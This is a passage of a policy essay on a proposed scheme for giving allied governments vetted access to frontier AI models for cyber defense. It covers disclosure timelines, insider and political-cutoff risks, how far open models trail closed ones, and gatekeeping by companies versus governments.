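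Parts of this scheme could happen without a new law. Under the June executive order, the government selects the "trusted partners", according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), and nothing prevents a president from selecting an allied institute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the unpublished American framework requires high-security storage and detailed access logs during the 30-day review. The same protections could cover allied testers.

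### One flaw in twelve countries

Suppose a Dutch agency that protects the power grid has permissive access. It uses the model to examine the software that controls the grid's substations, and the model finds a flaw that lets an outsider open circuit breakers remotely. Power companies in twelve countries use this software. Ten of the countries are in NATO, and the other two are Austria and Switzerland.

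On day 0, an engineer confirms the flaw by running an exploit on a spare controller in a laboratory. The host's software marks the exploit so that it can't leave the agency's workspace. The log belongs to the agency, so neither the developer nor the American government may use it to look for Dutch weaknesses.

On day 1, the agency reports the flaw to the software's maker. It also gives the product's name to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for flaws, so that others don't search for the same flaw. The United States would have to open the clearinghouse to allied governments for this step to work.

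On day 2, the Dutch agency writes a tearline, which says only that companies should switch off remote maintenance until a patch arrives. It sends the same text to the cyber agencies of all twelve countries. Austria and Switzerland are included because they share a power grid with their NATO neighbors, and a blackout there could spread to an ally.

| Recipient | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 9 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
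| Software maker | Full description | Full description | Finishes the patch | Publishes the patch |
| Cyber agencies in the ten NATO countries | Only the Dutch know | Workaround | Patch, in confidence | All restrictions end |
| Cyber agencies in Austria and Switzerland | Nothing | Workaround | Patch, in confidence | All restrictions end |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Patch and description |

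Including two more countries increases the risk of a leak somewhat. If each agency had an independent 1% chance of leaking the workaround early, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 9.6% with ten agencies to 11.4% with twelve. A leaked workaround would also reveal much less than a leaked exploit, since attackers would learn only that remote maintenance had a problem.

If the NSA has an intercepted message from hackers interested in this product, it can send that message separately to the allies cleared for it. It should not combine it with the warning, because the warning might then no longer reach all twelve countries.

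The hard part comes after day 12, because some power companies will keep the workaround for months while attackers can study the patch. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note that patching every flaw is often unnecessary, and that it is disruptive because utilities need their systems running all day. Ee and Kraprayoon's engineers would be more useful at this stage than another account with the model.

### Four failures

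The June export order led Anthropic to switch off two models over a jailbreak of one of them. Under the scheme, Commerce could have made Anthropic block the affected tasks in Fable 5 immediately. Vetted users of Mythos 5 could have kept working, because they already had permission for much of what the jailbreak unlocked. If officials suspected that a particular organization was passing its access to a foreign military, they could have suspended that organization without checking anyone's nationality. The controls lasted 18 days, so under the scheme someone would have had to renew them in writing on day 14.

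The scheme works only if Commerce follows it. If it were only a policy, Commerce could override it with another letter. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the department's export powers by law, and it might refuse, because those powers are useful against a developer that really is careless.

A cleared insider is harder to stop. Suppose an analyst at an allied agency copies two exploits a week by photographing the screen. The logs show nothing unusual, because writing exploits is the analyst's job. Catching the analyst might take four months, and by then about 35 exploits would be gone. But if every flaw goes to the software's maker within a day and the patch comes out on day 12, only three or four of those exploits would work against a fully updated system at any one time. Fast reporting therefore limits the damage even when vetting fails, but it doesn't protect owners who install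 patches slowly, as WannaCry's victims did.

The scheme offers less protection against an insider at the developer, who might get access to the model weights or every partner's data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly the third level of RAND's security scale. That level is designed to disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not a well-resourced state, so an insider working for such a state could defeat the scheme completely.

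Reflexive NOFORN marking would be less of a problem. The host would automatically mark outputs with the widest release the rules allow, and anyone who wanted a narrower marking would have to give a reason. The narrower marking would expire after 30 days unless someone renewed it. Each government could also publish how many findings it withheld from allies, so officials would face some criticism for sharing too little. Warnings would go over a network that allied staff can use, which would have helped the British officers in Iraq. However, if an American agency used its own copy of a model on a classified network to find a flaw, the agency's marking habits would still apply.

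The scheme does worst against a sudden political cutoff. Suppose a president quarrels with an ally over trade and wants to end its access that afternoon. The rules require 90 days' notice and let warnings and patches continue. But the president could call the quarrel an emergency, have an official renew the suspension every 14 days, and ignore the panel's questions. The developer would have to obey. Having to give written reasons would embarrass an administration that had none. That embarrassment, or pressure from other allies, might shorten the cutoff, but neither could force the administration to restore access.

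A partner should therefore prepare for losing access. It could keep an open model on its own computers, train staff to work without the best model, and have accounts with two developers. If both developers were American, this would protect the partner if one company cut off access, but not if the US government did. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, on how governments now think: "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere sells alternatives to American models, so he has an interest in saying this, but it is sensible advice for a power grid operator.

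The scheme also depends on partners being able to afford access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A small ally might qualify for permissive access but be unable to pay for enough of it to check its main systems. It could use a cheap model for routine searches and save the expensive one for its most important software, but it would still miss some flaws that a richer country would find.

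### Are a few months worth protecting?

Critics argue that tiers mainly hurt defenders. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* says that tiers don't stop attackers from getting capable models, while defenders who weren't selected can't scan their own code. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concludes that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run.

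The answer depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated the lag at about eight months, based on past trends. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt give three to seven months for Chinese models, many of which are open. AISI's July estimate for offensive cyber tasks was four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after the Anthropic model it roughly matched, so five months is a reasonable current figure. Some comparisons suggest a shorter lag. The earlier Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark at its launch, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. But one benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model can break into a network.

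No American access scheme can close this gap by restricting open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the government's own framework says nothing in it restricts those models.

A five-month lead can still matter. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite a British government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model five months behind would be less than half as capable as the leader. But the lead helps allies only if they get the model early. In the table below, the lead runs from the day the first American defenders get a closed model to the day attackers can download a comparable open one.

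| How long the ally waits | Head start with an 8-month lead | With a 5-month lead | With a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 month, for an American review | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 months, for a review by Congress | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 3 months, about as long as ENISA waited | 5 months | 2 months | None |

If an ally needs two months to find its worst flaws and install the patches, a three-month wait for access is tolerable when the lead over open models is eight months, but leaves no margin when the lead is five. With a three-month lead, the ally would be better off waiting for the open model, because nobody can switch it off.

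A shorter lead also changes which controls are worthwhile. Suppose a fresh review of every partner imposes a burden of 12 units in effort and delay for each new model, and prevents 3 units of harm a month until open models catch up. With an eight-month lead, the review prevents 24 units of harm, twice its burden. With five months it prevents 15, which is barely worthwhile, and with three months it prevents only 9 and should be dropped. Login keys, logs and a single inspection of each organization are much easier to justify when the lead is short, because partners bear most of the burden once and use them for every later model.

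As the lead shrinks, the supplier should first drop waiting periods for allies, then the separate approval for each model. It should keep identity checks and logs longest. R Street's objection is strong against a scheme like the original Glasswing, which had a short list of members and no way to apply, but weaker against one that sends patches to everyone and admits any competent defender.

The objection would be entirely right only if open models caught up with the best closed ones and stayed level with them. Tiers would then protect nothing, and governments should spend the money on patching instead.

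### When an ally wants to attack

An ally with permissive access to the model could use it to break into another country's networks. The organizations that defend a country's networks often have close ties to the ones that attack other countries', as with Britain's NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. A promise to use the model only for defense would be hard to check.

The supplier is also in a poor position to demand it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Allies will reasonably ask why the rule applies only to them. One answer is that the developer and its government would share the blame for an ally's attack they did not help plan, and the victim might retaliate against both.

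The host can make misuse harder by checking who controls the target. Before the model attacks a system, the partner would place a random code on it, and the host would confirm that the code was there. A partner rehearsing an attack on the Dutch grid could easily do this, but one attacking a foreign ministry would first have to break in by other means. The check wouldn't work for source code, because an agency could ask the model to find flaws in an email program to protect its own staff, then use those flaws against foreign users of the same program.

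The duty to tell the maker within a day would close part of this gap, because a flaw loses most of its value for espionage once targets install a patch. An intelligence agency could still attack in the first few days, or pretend that the model had found nothing. Comparing the host's record of outputs with the reports the maker received would expose such a lie, and the scheme should require this at least occasionally.

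Some allies will want to plan cyberattacks jointly with the United States. They should negotiate that in a separate military agreement with its own oversight, since mixing it with defensive access would make every hospital's application look like a weapons request. Refusing allies defensive access would prevent few attacks, because the allies most able to attack already have skilled hackers, and all of them can download an open model a few months later.

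### Companies or governments as gatekeepers

Anthropic chose many of Glasswing's foreign members using criteria that no voter in any country had approved. RUSI asks who sets the tiers and on what published criteria. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that only the government, not a company, has the classified intelligence needed to judge which defenders matter most to national security.

The government has been no more open. It has not explained its June order or published its framework. The Next Web cites a CNBC source who expected Gold Eagle to put the White House in charge of approving which companies get new models. The Stimson Center warns that an administration can use safety restrictions as political leverage over the industry, so the public should also judge these restrictions by their effects on democratic accountability.

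Companies that negotiate with Washington one at a time are easy to pressure. RUSI thinks a shared standard would help them resist, but notes that they may not want to, since a close relationship with the government helps them win contracts. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's AI Office, whose power to evaluate general-purpose models comes from a published law.

Under the scheme, companies approve individual applicants and governments decide which countries qualify, because the two fail in different ways. A company can approve a Belgian hospital in two days, and a mistake affects one account. A government is slower, but it can answer to a legislature for deciding that Belgium qualifies and India doesn't. Neither should rule on appeals against its own decisions.

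Because the government lists the eligible countries and the developer chooses the customers, each can blame the other when something goes wrong. Each approval should therefore include the name of the person who gave it. Having a name would have helped Glasswing's members in allied countries in July, when they were still waiting for Mythos 5 and it was unclear whom they should ask.
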